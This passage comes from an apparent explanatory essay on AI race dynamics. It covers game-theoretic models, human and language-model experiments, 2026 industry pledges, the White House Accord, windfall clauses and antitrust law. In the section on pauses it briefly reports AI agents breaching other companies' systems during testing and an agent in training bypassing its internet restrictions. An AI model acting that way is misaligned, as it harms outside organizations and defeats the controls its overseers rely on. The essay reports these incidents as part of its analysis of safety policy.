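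Fudenberg and Koh also derive an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any given date, for firms that reason well and start level at the threshold. A firm can guarantee itself a minimum profit by pausing and letting its rival lead. The rival would lose its own profits in a disaster, so it has reason to be careful, and its care also protects the paused firm. Each firm can count on this protection at later dates too, which raises the profit it can guarantee itself at earlier ones. No equilibrium can leave a firm with less than this guaranteed profit, which limits how likely a disaster can be. The result requires a discount rate above α and a safety threshold that rises at more than half of racing speed. It gives only an upper bound, so the actual probability could be lower.

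### Hidden models and slow news

An AI company may have a better model in its laboratory than the one it sells. Fudenberg and Koh add this possibility to their analysis by assuming that a new capability becomes visible only after a fixed lag, when the firm deploys it. A firm can then race in secret, and by the time its rival finds out, the firm has a lead it can keep permanently.

Racing together is an equilibrium at any lag. Whether pacing is one too depends on the hazard:

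- Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is.
- Between the cutoffs, pacing survives up to a critical lag. With the yearly rates above and a constant hazard, this is about 10 months at a hazard of 0.51 percent and almost 9 years at 0.6 percent.
- From the upper cutoff on, pacing survives any lag, because a firm would rather pace even if it could race unseen.

These lags look generous because the rates are low. If every rate were ten times as high, each lag would be a tenth as long, and the 9 years would shrink to less than 11 months. The extension also assumes that a model creates neither profit nor danger until its developer deploys it, but a powerful system can do harm inside a laboratory.

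Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest that each company host an embedded evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. This would shorten the lag without requiring firms to deploy earlier.

When a firm cannot restart after stopping, slow news of the stop can keep both firms racing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm advances at full speed until it stops for good, and that its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. Danger comes only from further development, so it ends once both have stopped. In one example, a race lasts a year on average before disaster strikes. If news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive, racing forever is an equilibrium, because disaster will probably strike before a firm that stops alone sees its rival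 follow. With faster news, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would prefer to stop second and keep the lead it gains in the meantime.

That result assumes that each firm is sure its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that the rival may be a type that never stops. Suppose, in the same example, each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that the other is rational:

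| Average delay before news of a stop arrives | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| 3 years | Stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria |
| 1 year | Every equilibrium is an endless race, which ends in disaster |
| 6 months | An endless race is no longer certain |

Shortening the time it takes a firm to learn that its rival has stopped makes the agreement harder to keep at first, but shortening it further makes it easier. When the news takes three years, a firm that waits for proof runs a large risk in the meantime, so it may as well stop at the agreed moment. When the news takes one year, the risk of waiting is small enough that both firms wait for proof, and neither ever stops. When it takes six months, a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow soon enough to make the risk worth taking.

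The number of firms matters little if all of them are rational and immediately see when another stops. Fudenberg and Koh note that their limit on how far the technology advances holds for any number of firms. Each firm knows that the remaining firms will see it stop, and the last firm left also prefers to stop. Doubt about whether rivals will stop is a bigger problem in a larger group, because a single rival that never stops leaves everyone in danger.

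### Why a shared catastrophe might fail to deter

A higher hazard favours restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models, but in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when developers deploy, and voluntary pauses are unlikely to work.

The model has two developers, and the game ends when one of them deploys artificial general intelligence. Suppose the system is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the developer that deployed it wins a prize V and the other gets nothing. If it is unsafe, both lose D. Deployment costs I. The expected payoffs are

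- πV − (1 − π)D − I for the developer that goes first, and
- −(1 − π)D for the other.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines and cancels, so going first is better than going second whenever V exceeds I/π. If π is one half and I is 10, the prize V must exceed 20.

Deployment has a positive expected payoff only if the prize V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. When D is 100, this threshold is 120. Developers deploy at an expected loss for prizes between 20 and 120, a range the paper calls the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the upper end moves to 1,020 and the lower end stays at 20, so a worse catastrophe widens the range.

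The catastrophe cancels out of a developer's choice between deploying and waiting only if the developer expects its rival to deploy anyway. With a prize of 60, deploying first is worth −30 and letting the rival deploy is worth −50, so a developer that expects its rival to deploy goes first. If it expects the rival to wait, it does better by waiting too, because both get 0 when neither deploys. The catastrophe affects this choice because waiting prevents it. With these payoffs, mutual restraint is an equilibrium whenever deployment has a negative expected payoff.

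*Strategic Preemption* uses this reasoning for nuclear deterrence, where peace continues if a state waits, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. For AI, the paper assumes that the rival accelerates by default. It contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which developers choose whether to cooperate before the race begins, and restraint becomes stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first.

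Pessimists have a good reply if the prize keeps growing. Suppose both developers wait when the prize is 60 but expect it to pass 120, at which point someone will deploy. Each would then want to deploy just before the other, at 119, or at 118 to preempt that, and so on down to 20. Restraint unravels for the same reason it does before a known final period. To prevent this, developers need reason to think that safety will keep pace with the prize, or that the agreement will last.

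The two approaches reach different conclusions because of three assumptions. In the pre-emption model, a single irreversible act ends the contest, the second developer is left with nothing, and each developer assumes its rival will not return its restraint. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms advance gradually and can reverse course, a firm that is behind still earns a profit, and rivals can respond to restraint with restraint. The pre-emption model fits best if a short lead is enough to win permanently. The gradual model seems the better guide as long as several companies release competing systems and profit from them, although that could change near the end of a race.

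A developer is more likely to pre-empt its rivals if it thinks its own system is safer than theirs. If it gives its own system a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent, letting the rival go first adds ten percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. With D at 100, avoiding that added risk is worth 10, which equals the cost of deployment, so the developer would go first even for a negligible prize. A larger catastrophe would strengthen this motive. *Strategic Preemption* calls it the saviour premium, and it can affect the developers who worry most about safety. A credible outside comparison of safety standards might reduce it, if developers are wrong to think their rivals less safe.

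### When it helps to know a rival's position

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. For two teams with full enmity and μ = 5, which means skill matters much more than risk-taking, their formulas give a 5 percent chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability and 19 percent if all capabilities are public.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, show how much this depends on the rule that the team with the highest score always wins. In their model, a higher score (capability minus safety) only makes a win more likely, and a parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how much more likely. A team that is 0.1 ahead wins 65 percent of the time when m = 6 and 88 percent of the time when m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes that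 of Armstrong and colleagues.

Publishing capabilities has two opposite effects. Rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, because both expect the leader to win, but those who discover that they are close cut safety steeply. When the race is less decisive, a team gains less by cutting safety, and close rivals who know each other's position become much more careful. Teams that know only their own capability adjust more slowly. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9 and μ = 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was safer than private information up to m = 6 and more dangerous beyond that.

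The warning about disclosure therefore applies to races in which a small lead settles the outcome, and even there its importance varies. With this simulation's settings, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues for a fully decisive race give a 49.5 percent chance of disaster whether capabilities are public or private. The large gap between 5 and 19 percent appears only when skill counts for much more than risk-taking. Another of their findings still holds: teams that know nothing about capabilities, even their own, are always at least as safe as teams that know only their own.

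Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War history. In the late 1950s the United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and hurried to catch up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so earlier disclosure might have slowed the build-up. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, showed how close the two space programmes were and pushed the United States to speed up. These cases show that both effects are plausible, but because they were chosen to fit the model, we can't infer from them which effect is more common.

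Under an agreement, information also lets rivals respond to a breach. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves point out that information could raise everyone's welfare in a model where states can make their conduct depend on each other's. To respond to a breach, a developer needs to know whether its rival has gone faster than it promised, but does not need to know who is ahead. An embedded evaluator could report whether a developer has kept its promise without publishing who is ahead, which would limit the danger that close rivals discover how close they are.

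*Strategic Preemption* lists three ways to verify what rivals are doing: monitoring of computing hardware, independent safety audits and requirements to make systems interpretable. Hardware monitoring can reveal a large training run. But a developer that finds a more efficient method can advance without using more hardware, and detecting this requires access to its models.

Verification may also work better early in a race than late. If monitoring shows that a rival is years away from a usable system, the leader can take its time over safety. Late in the race, monitoring may show that the leader is about to deploy, and a laggard that expects to lose everything may then rush out an unsafe system. *Strategic Preemption* calls this breakout, and recommends combining verification with a share of the prize for the loser, so that a developer that expects defeat still has something to lose.

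## What experiments and the pledges of 2026 show about voluntary restraint

Race models rest on assumptions about how developers respond to danger and to each other. Evidence about those assumptions comes from experiments in which people and language models play small AI-race games, and from what AI companies did in 2026.

### People playing developers

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the source of the 59 and 68 units in the first section. They recruited people online, paired them at random and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose safe development and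 2 if both chose unsafe development. If they chose differently, the one who chose unsafe development earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6.

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Losers faced no risk of a setback, however many unsafe choices they had made.

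With a maximum of 10 percent, the game is hardly a dilemma, because two players who are always unsafe earn about 61 units each on average, slightly more than the 59 they would get by always being safe. Two players who are always unsafe earn 27 each with a maximum of 60 percent, and 7 with a maximum of 90 percent.

The main analysis covers 338 of the 471 people recruited and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. Players chose unsafe development 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. Before collecting data, Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose unsafe development less often at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but the results did not show this. A player's taste for gambling, measured beforehand, did not predict unsafe choices either. The researchers added the 10 percent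 group later, after seeing that people did not behave as the original model predicted.

The rules may explain part of this. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and one player is always safe. The other needs only one unsafe choice to win outright. Even when the maximum risk of a setback is 90 percent, that one choice carries only a 10 percent risk, and it raises the player's expected payoff from 59 to 99. A high maximum therefore penalizes repeated unsafe choices but does little to deter the first one.

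The rival's previous move was a better predictor. For a player who had just chosen safe, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe rather than safe. A self-enforcing agreement relies on this kind of response. But in an analysis that allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the estimate falls to about 1.3 times and narrowly misses conventional statistical significance. Some of the apparent retaliation may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

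The finding in the paper's title is also less certain than it sounds. When both players had just chosen the safe option, those who were behind were more likely to switch to the unsafe one, but this was statistically significant only after the researchers also accounted for first-round choices. They had not planned these analyses in advance, and they warn against treating the associations as causal.

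The experiment did not test an agreement, because players could not make promises. It also left out the hazard externality, since a setback hurt only the player whose choices had caused it. Because every player faced one rival and the same prize, the results can't show how much of the recklessness came from competition. They suggest that a developer may not become much more careful just because the danger to itself grows.

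### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the game against copies of themselves. The table gives the share of unsafe choices for people and for the five models whose results the paper breaks down by risk. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Maximum risk | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano | People | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
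|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3% | 57.7% | 64.0% | 83.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 60% | 15.1% | 49.6% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 72.3% | 80.1% |
| 90% | 14.5% | 56.7% | 56.4% | 62.6% | 53.9% | 69.9% |

Each figure for a model comes from only ten races. GPT-5.4-nano played much like the human average, but people varied far more. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns of play and found all eleven among the human players, while nearly all races of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell into two. A simulated industry of copies of one model would therefore miss much of the variety among rivals, which matters if one developer that never stops can endanger everyone.

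Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in 33 percent of its first five rounds. It was almost always unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent, so the overall figure implies that it was almost always safe at 60 percent too. This pattern gives two players the highest payoff if both always do the same thing. A model playing against its own copy can reach this outcome without any threat or promise, but a company can't assume that its rivals will act as it does.

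GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16.2 percent of the time in races with three players, 26.8 percent with four and 21.9 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe between 83.7 and 87.0 percent of the time in these races, well above its rate with two players. The extra rivals may not be the reason, because the larger games also had different payoffs and longer instructions, and Pham and colleagues ran no matching two-player race.

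Their other tests give more reason for caution. When they changed the description of a company's executive from very cautious to very fond of risk, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In a check of comprehension, a separate, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the game's rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. It is unclear how well the other models understood the game. The human experiment is the better guide to real developers, even though its players had only a few pounds at stake.

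### A pledge that depended on no one else

Companies have much more to lose than the players in these games, and they can make promises. Anthropic made one of the best-known, promising to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

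The original promise could have limited Anthropic's speed, but Anthropic judged its own safeguards and was free to rewrite the policy. Breaking the promise could damage its reputation but would not set off the retaliation that sustains an agreement, because no rival had slowed down in return.

The revised policy is closer to what a self-interested firm would do in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm with a lead can gain by slowing down on its own.

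Gan estimates what would happen if one of three laboratories cut its capability research to the level set by the best common rule and kept it there for the whole takeoff period. The other two would cut theirs in response, but only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the improvement that the same rule would bring if it bound all three. One company's pledge can therefore help, but it is a poor substitute for a common rule.

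### Pauses after a company's own incidents

Several laboratories slowed down between July and September, after their own systems caused trouble. In July, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI (2026) says in *Path to Astra* that it then paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until 28 August.

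Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. It later announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Nolan (2026) reported that Meta soon became the third major laboratory to disclose a breach of another company's systems during safety testing.

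OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that the company was pausing other training of its most capable models and any use of them that involved outside tools. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had also shelved a public release planned for October.

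These pauses limited speed, unlike a promise to carry out more tests. But the public learned of them mainly from the companies, and a company that restarted early would not have broken any promise to a rival. OpenAI's condition for resuming training in September was its own confidence in additional safeguards, regardless of what other laboratories did.

The two-firm example shows why such pauses need no agreement. Suppose one firm learns from an accident that each unit of its own speed is twice as dangerous as it had thought, while its rival's speed is no more dangerous than before. The firm now expects to lose 2 from each extra unit instead of 1, so it slows from 12.5 to about 7.6. Its rival stays at about 12.4. The chance of disaster is then 28 percent, which is lower than the 37.5 percent it would have been at the old speeds but higher than the 25 percent the firms had believed they were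 accepting.

In this example, the firm slows down only to protect itself and still ignores the harm to its rival and to outsiders. Fear of lawsuits or lost customers could have the same effect. When several companies have accidents within weeks of each other, as in 2026, they may all slow down at about the same time without coordinating. If a company that had suffered no incident paused on condition that others paused too, that would be much better evidence that an agreement was having an effect.

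### The promise to admit outside evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to working with outside evaluators embedded in the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this, as Yeni Şafak (2026) reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*. These promises concerned what outsiders could see and did not limit how fast either company could develop AI.

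It could still make a later speed limit easier to keep by shortening the detection lag, as Fudenberg and Koh suggested, provided someone outside the host company learns what the evaluators find. If only the company's managers see the reports, its rivals know no more than before.

The two companies made matching promises, so if one sent its evaluators away, the other could do the same in response. That threat is weak, though, because a company that wanted to race in secret might not mind it much. Losing the trust of governments and its own employees would probably hurt it more.

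### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. According to the text quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026), each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess it, and an independent board committee will oversee the results.

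These commitments all concern safety controls. In Gan's model, audits can lower risk by increasing safety work, but each laboratory still gains as much as before from going faster. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump praised the last part, telling reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*.

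The outside audits add to companies' own testing, but rivals may learn little from them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories have no common auditor appointed by the government and no single method of testing. They agreed only to meet regularly to work out standards. Gan adds that they need not publish the results and face no penalty for a breach. A company with weak controls could therefore fail an audit without its competitors finding out, and if they did find out, they would have no agreed response.

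The accord might still be useful as groundwork for a speed limit, because a company with an auditor and an internal record of its models' capabilities could prove compliance more easily. The signatories also wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. That would give the audits legal force but, as Gan notes, would still leave each company to choose its own speed. On the same day, Trump issued an executive order that dealt mainly with terminology. He directed the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days.

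### Proposals and a new delay in November

In November, Gan still described the accord as voluntary. The industry's most ambitious ideas that month were also still proposals, including the common limits suggested by OpenAI's chief scientist and the speed cap that Amodei wanted to make law.

In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. If the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei wrote, a six-week delay gives up a considerable part of a lead. Mynavi News reported the delay together with his proposals for legislation, which suggest that he did not expect his own company's restraint to be enough. A matching delay by a rival, especially one that had not had a recent accident of its own, would be stronger evidence of mutual restraint than any of the summer's pauses.

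## Sharing the prize or the discoveries, and whose interests an agreement serves

A company that promises to slow down still wants the prize, so it has a reason to break its promise. Developers could instead agree to make winning less valuable by giving away part of the prize or publishing their discoveries. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that companies are more likely to cooperate if they would lose little by being the only one to cooperate and gain little by cheating. Both the loss and the gain are smaller when the winner keeps less of the prize.

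### Giving the prize away

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, a promise by AI developers to donate a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. They intended it to spread the benefits of AI. Bova and colleagues added the clause to the model of Armstrong and colleagues to test whether it would also make the race safer.

Let g be the share of the prize that the winner gives away. Let d, which Bova and colleagues call donation enmity, measure how much a firm minds the money going to those causes. At d = 0 a firm values a donation as much as keeping the money, and at d = 1 it thinks the donation is as bad as a disaster. If the winner's safety level is s and ordinary enmity is e, the expected payoffs are

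- s(1 − gd) for the winner, and
- s[(1 − g)(1 − e) + g(1 − d)] for a loser.

A firm values the donation equally whoever makes it, so firms compete only for the part the winner keeps. They behave as if enmity had fallen from e to e(1 − g)/(1 − gd). In the earlier example with public capabilities, the leader had a margin of 0.1 over the runner-up, enmity was 0.5, and the leader cut its safety to 0.2. The table adds a windfall clause, with d at 0.4.

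| Share given away | Enmity in effect | Leader's safety | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 87% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The leader does best by giving away 87 percent of the prize, the smallest share that makes complete safety its best choice. That leaves it only 13 percent, but without the clause it would face an 80 percent chance of a disaster that left it with nothing.

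Firms might also sign before they know who is ahead. Without the clause, a race between two firms with enmity of 0.5 and μ = 2 ends in disaster 23 percent of the time and is worth 0.58 to each firm on average. If they pledge the whole prize, the race is completely safe and worth 1 − d to each, so they gain by signing if d is below about 0.42. With five firms, the chance of disaster without the clause is 45 percent, and firms gain by signing if d is below 0.67. They would then sign even if they disliked the donations somewhat more than a rival's victory. Bova and colleagues find throughout their model that firms gain more from the clause when the race is more dangerous.

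They also argue that an early clause is credible, because firms that later learn their positions would rarely want to leave it. A pledge of the whole prize looks less credible under their formulas. In the two-firm race with d at 0.4, such a pledge is worth 0.6 to the leader. A leader that is more than 0.3 ahead could get more than that without the clause, which happens in 72 percent of races. Most of those leaders are so far ahead that they would choose complete safety anyway, so their leaving would do no harm. But in 16 percent of all races, the leader would leave and then take some risk. Fewer leaders would leave a weaker pledge, but it would also give less protection in close races.

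The result depends on three conditions. Every competitor has to sign, because a firm that hasn't signed would still race for the full prize. Bova and colleagues therefore suggest a contract that takes effect only once all have joined. The winner also has to pay, but a firm with transformative AI might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. Finally, a disaster has to leave every firm with nothing, because the clause makes firms care less about who wins, and they then become careful only because they still want to survive.

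In the two-firm numerical example, if the winner gave away its whole prize of 82, total speed would fall from 25 to 4.5, as it did when a lottery awarded the prize. But each firm would earn only 6.8 instead of the 32.5 it gets from racing, so it would agree only if it valued each donated unit at nearly a third or more of a unit of its own money.

If the winner instead gave half the prize to the loser, total speed would also be 4.5 and each firm would earn 47.8. Selfish firms would accept that, and neither would gain by secretly speeding up afterwards. But a contract that divides profits between competitors looks much more like a cartel than a charitable pledge does.

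### Publishing every discovery

Laboratories could share their discoveries instead of the prize, so that none could get ahead. Gan considers what would happen if every laboratory published all its findings about capabilities at once. They would all work from the same frontier and reach the end of the takeoff period on the same day. Research would then no longer improve any laboratory's chance at the prize, which would remove the contest incentive.

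Publishing all discoveries also removes the hazard externality. When three laboratories work separately, extra research by one brings its own rewards forward in full, but that laboratory takes into account only a third of the added hazard. When they publish everything, its research moves the shared frontier only a third as far as the same effort by all three would, so its benefit from arriving sooner also falls to a third. All three laboratories now have identical payoffs, so the speed that is best for one is best for the group.

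Publication would therefore slow the laboratories as much as the best common rule, which in Gan's main scenario lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent. Gan assumes, however, that research has no development costs and affects a laboratory only through timing and danger. In the two-firm example, where each firm pays for its own development, publication would bring total speed to 4.5, below the joint optimum of 6, because each firm would pay the whole cost of its research but share the results with its rival. Without development costs, total speed under publication and the joint optimum would both be 9, and Gan's result would hold exactly.

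Real releases fall short of the ideal in three ways:

- They come late, which gives the publisher a head start. With Gan's numbers, a laboratory six months ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 44 percent of the time instead of 33, so part of the contest returns.
- Laboratories keep some research private, and that research again rewards whoever is fastest.
- Published findings reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out.

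Private research is probably the hardest of these to prevent. If two laboratories published everything and a third read their work while hiding its own, the third would always be ahead. Gan does not claim that publication would enforce itself. Someone would have to inspect each laboratory's unpublished work, and even a report on how much computing power goes to safety would not reveal a hidden discovery. If the arrangement collapsed, the laboratories could stop publishing but could not take back what they had already published, which newcomers might use to enter the race.

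### Promises to help the leader

A developer can also drop out of the race. In 2018 OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first (quoted in Askell et al.).

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the effect of such a promise depends on how close the remaining rivals are to the leader. Suppose three teams have public capabilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.5, and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 because the second team is so close. If the second team withdraws, the leader's margin over its nearest rival grows to 0.5 and it chooses complete safety. But if the third team's capability is 0.85, the leader raises its safety only to 0.3. A promise by one developer therefore achieves little when several are within months of each other.

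Keeping the promise could also leave a firm much worse off. If one firm in the two-firm example withdrew for good, the other would have no rival to beat and would slow to 4.5. The firm that stayed would earn 86.5 and the firm that left would earn 9.0, compared with 32.5 each from racing. The firm that stayed could pay the other enough to make both better off than racing, but a promise to assist does not by itself include such a payment. The company that made the promise would also have to judge whether its rival was close enough and careful enough to deserve help, at a time when it had the most to lose by helping.

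### Whether firms would choose the right speed

Even if an agreement holds, the firms may have agreed on the wrong speed. In the two-firm example, they choose a speed of 6 instead of the efficient 4 because they ignore the harm to people outside the industry.

Firms can also agree to go too slowly. Suppose each firm's revenue from progress is 3·ln X instead of 9·ln X, where X is total speed. The firms' joint gain is then 6·ln X, down from 18·ln X. The public gets the difference through cheaper and better products, so society's total benefit is still 20·ln X. If the prize rises from 82 to 94, the firms still race at 25. If they decided together, they would choose a speed of 2, where 6/X = 3. The efficient speed is still 4, but the firms would ignore most of what customers lose by waiting.

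The firms choose the efficient speed only if they bear the same share of the costs of speed as they capture of its benefits. In the original example, they capture 18 of every 20 units of benefit (90 percent) and bear 3 of every 5 units of cost (60 percent), so the speed that is best for them jointly is 90/60, or 1.5, times the efficient speed. With other payoff formulas, this ratio may not give the exact speed, but the two shares must still be equal for one more unit of speed at the efficient level.

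| Case | Firms' share of benefits | Firms' share of costs | Efficient speed | Speed the firms choose together | Society's payoff at that speed | Society's payoff if they race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90% | 60% | 4 | 6 | 5.8 | −60.6 |
| Disaster costs outsiders 1,800 instead of 200 | 90% | 14% | 0.95 | 6 | −90 | −461 |
| Customers get most of the benefit | 30% | 60% | 4 | 2 | 3.9 | −60.6 |

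In all three cases the agreement is much better for society than the race. The agreed pace is furthest from what is best for society when a disaster would mostly hurt outsiders, because the firms then have less reason to slow down. But customers may also get most of the benefits, which gives the firms less reason to speed up. Without estimates of how much of the harm would fall on outsiders and how much of the benefit would go to customers, nobody can say whether a pace chosen by the laboratories would be too fast or too slow.

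In the original example, each firm prefers any common speed between about 0.42 and 25 to racing, so the firms' willingness to sign an agreement does not show that its speed is efficient. If outsiders stood to lose 1,800, the efficient speed would be 0.95, and a binding rule at that speed would leave each firm with 39.1, compared with 32.5 from racing. A government could therefore account for the public's losses when choosing the speed and still leave both firms better off.

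### Safety agreement or cartel

An agreement to slow down can be harmful if the danger is small. Suppose the two firms' technology cannot cause a disaster and the public's benefit is 32·ln X instead of 2·ln X. The firms would then race at a total speed of 50, which is also the efficient speed. An agreement would cut the total speed to 18 and raise each firm's payoff from 51 to 58, but make the public worse off. The firms gain from slowing down together whether or not the technology is dangerous, so they have a motive to exaggerate the danger.

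Critics suspected something like this in the autumn of 2026, when AI companies sought a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging" (Mondaq, *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). He meant that established companies would use the rules to keep others out. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the request a pretext for building a cartel (Clubic, *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*).

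Keeping newcomers out has a mixed effect in race models, because fewer competitors can mean a slower race. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two laboratories, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. But the model does not include prices, so it leaves out what customers would lose if two companies controlled the market.

Cooperation on safety could also reduce safety. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to cut emissions more than the law required. AI companies that wrote a common safety standard could agree not to exceed it. They would save money, and none would lose customers to a more careful rival.

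Defenders of cooperation reply that companies can stop competing on safety and still compete on everything else. Askell and colleagues contrast a race to the bottom on safety with a price war. Companies would like to escape both, but a price war benefits customers, and antitrust law rightly keeps it going. Gan thinks the race model supports treating rules on research pace and safety separately from agreements on prices or output. Under a common limit on research, each laboratory could still set its own prices and would have more computing power left for customers. But customers would wait longer for better AI models, and Gan accepts that we cannot tell from the race model whether they would gain overall or whether an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

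A limit on releases directly restricts what companies sell, while a limit on research is easier to separate from output. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the laboratories had put themselves in a difficult position by calling for a slowdown. They could have emphasised shared safety procedures that would slow releases as a consequence. That approach would be easier to defend but, like the White House Accord, would leave the race largely intact.

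American law has no clear exception for a safety pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons. A formal joint pause could be treated this way, according to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). Even if a court did consider the reasons, it might not accept safety as a defence, since the Supreme Court rejected that defence from engineers who had banned competitive bidding. Federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and began asking for views on new ones in February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's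 antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for work on safety, Mondaq reports. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let companies share information about serious threats, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, but that is much narrower than permission to agree on a pace of development. AI subscribers filed a proposed class action on 18 September that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of unlawfully agreeing to slow development, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

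The legal risk is greatest for the agreements most likely to work. A company that pauses on its own faces little risk under Section 1, because it has made no agreement. But Felstead points out that the commitments, notices to rivals, verification and penalties that would make a joint pause effective would also prove in court that an agreement existed. Separate contracts between each laboratory and the same auditor would be easier to defend, but they would still carry some risk, because one company's failed test could stop another company's work.

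Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop when their systems reach specified capabilities, because developers who obey a law are not conspiring with each other. Legislators, unlike the firms, could also consider the public's losses when setting the limit.

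## Strict liability for the harm a developer causes

The law could also let developers choose their own speed and make them pay for the harm it does, however careful they were.

Strict liability is attractive because no regulator has to work out the right amount of precaution. A developer that will pay for all the harm it causes has its own reason to prevent any harm that is cheaper to prevent than to pay for. The argument depends on four premises:

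- Courts can establish which developer caused the harm.
- The damages equal the whole loss.
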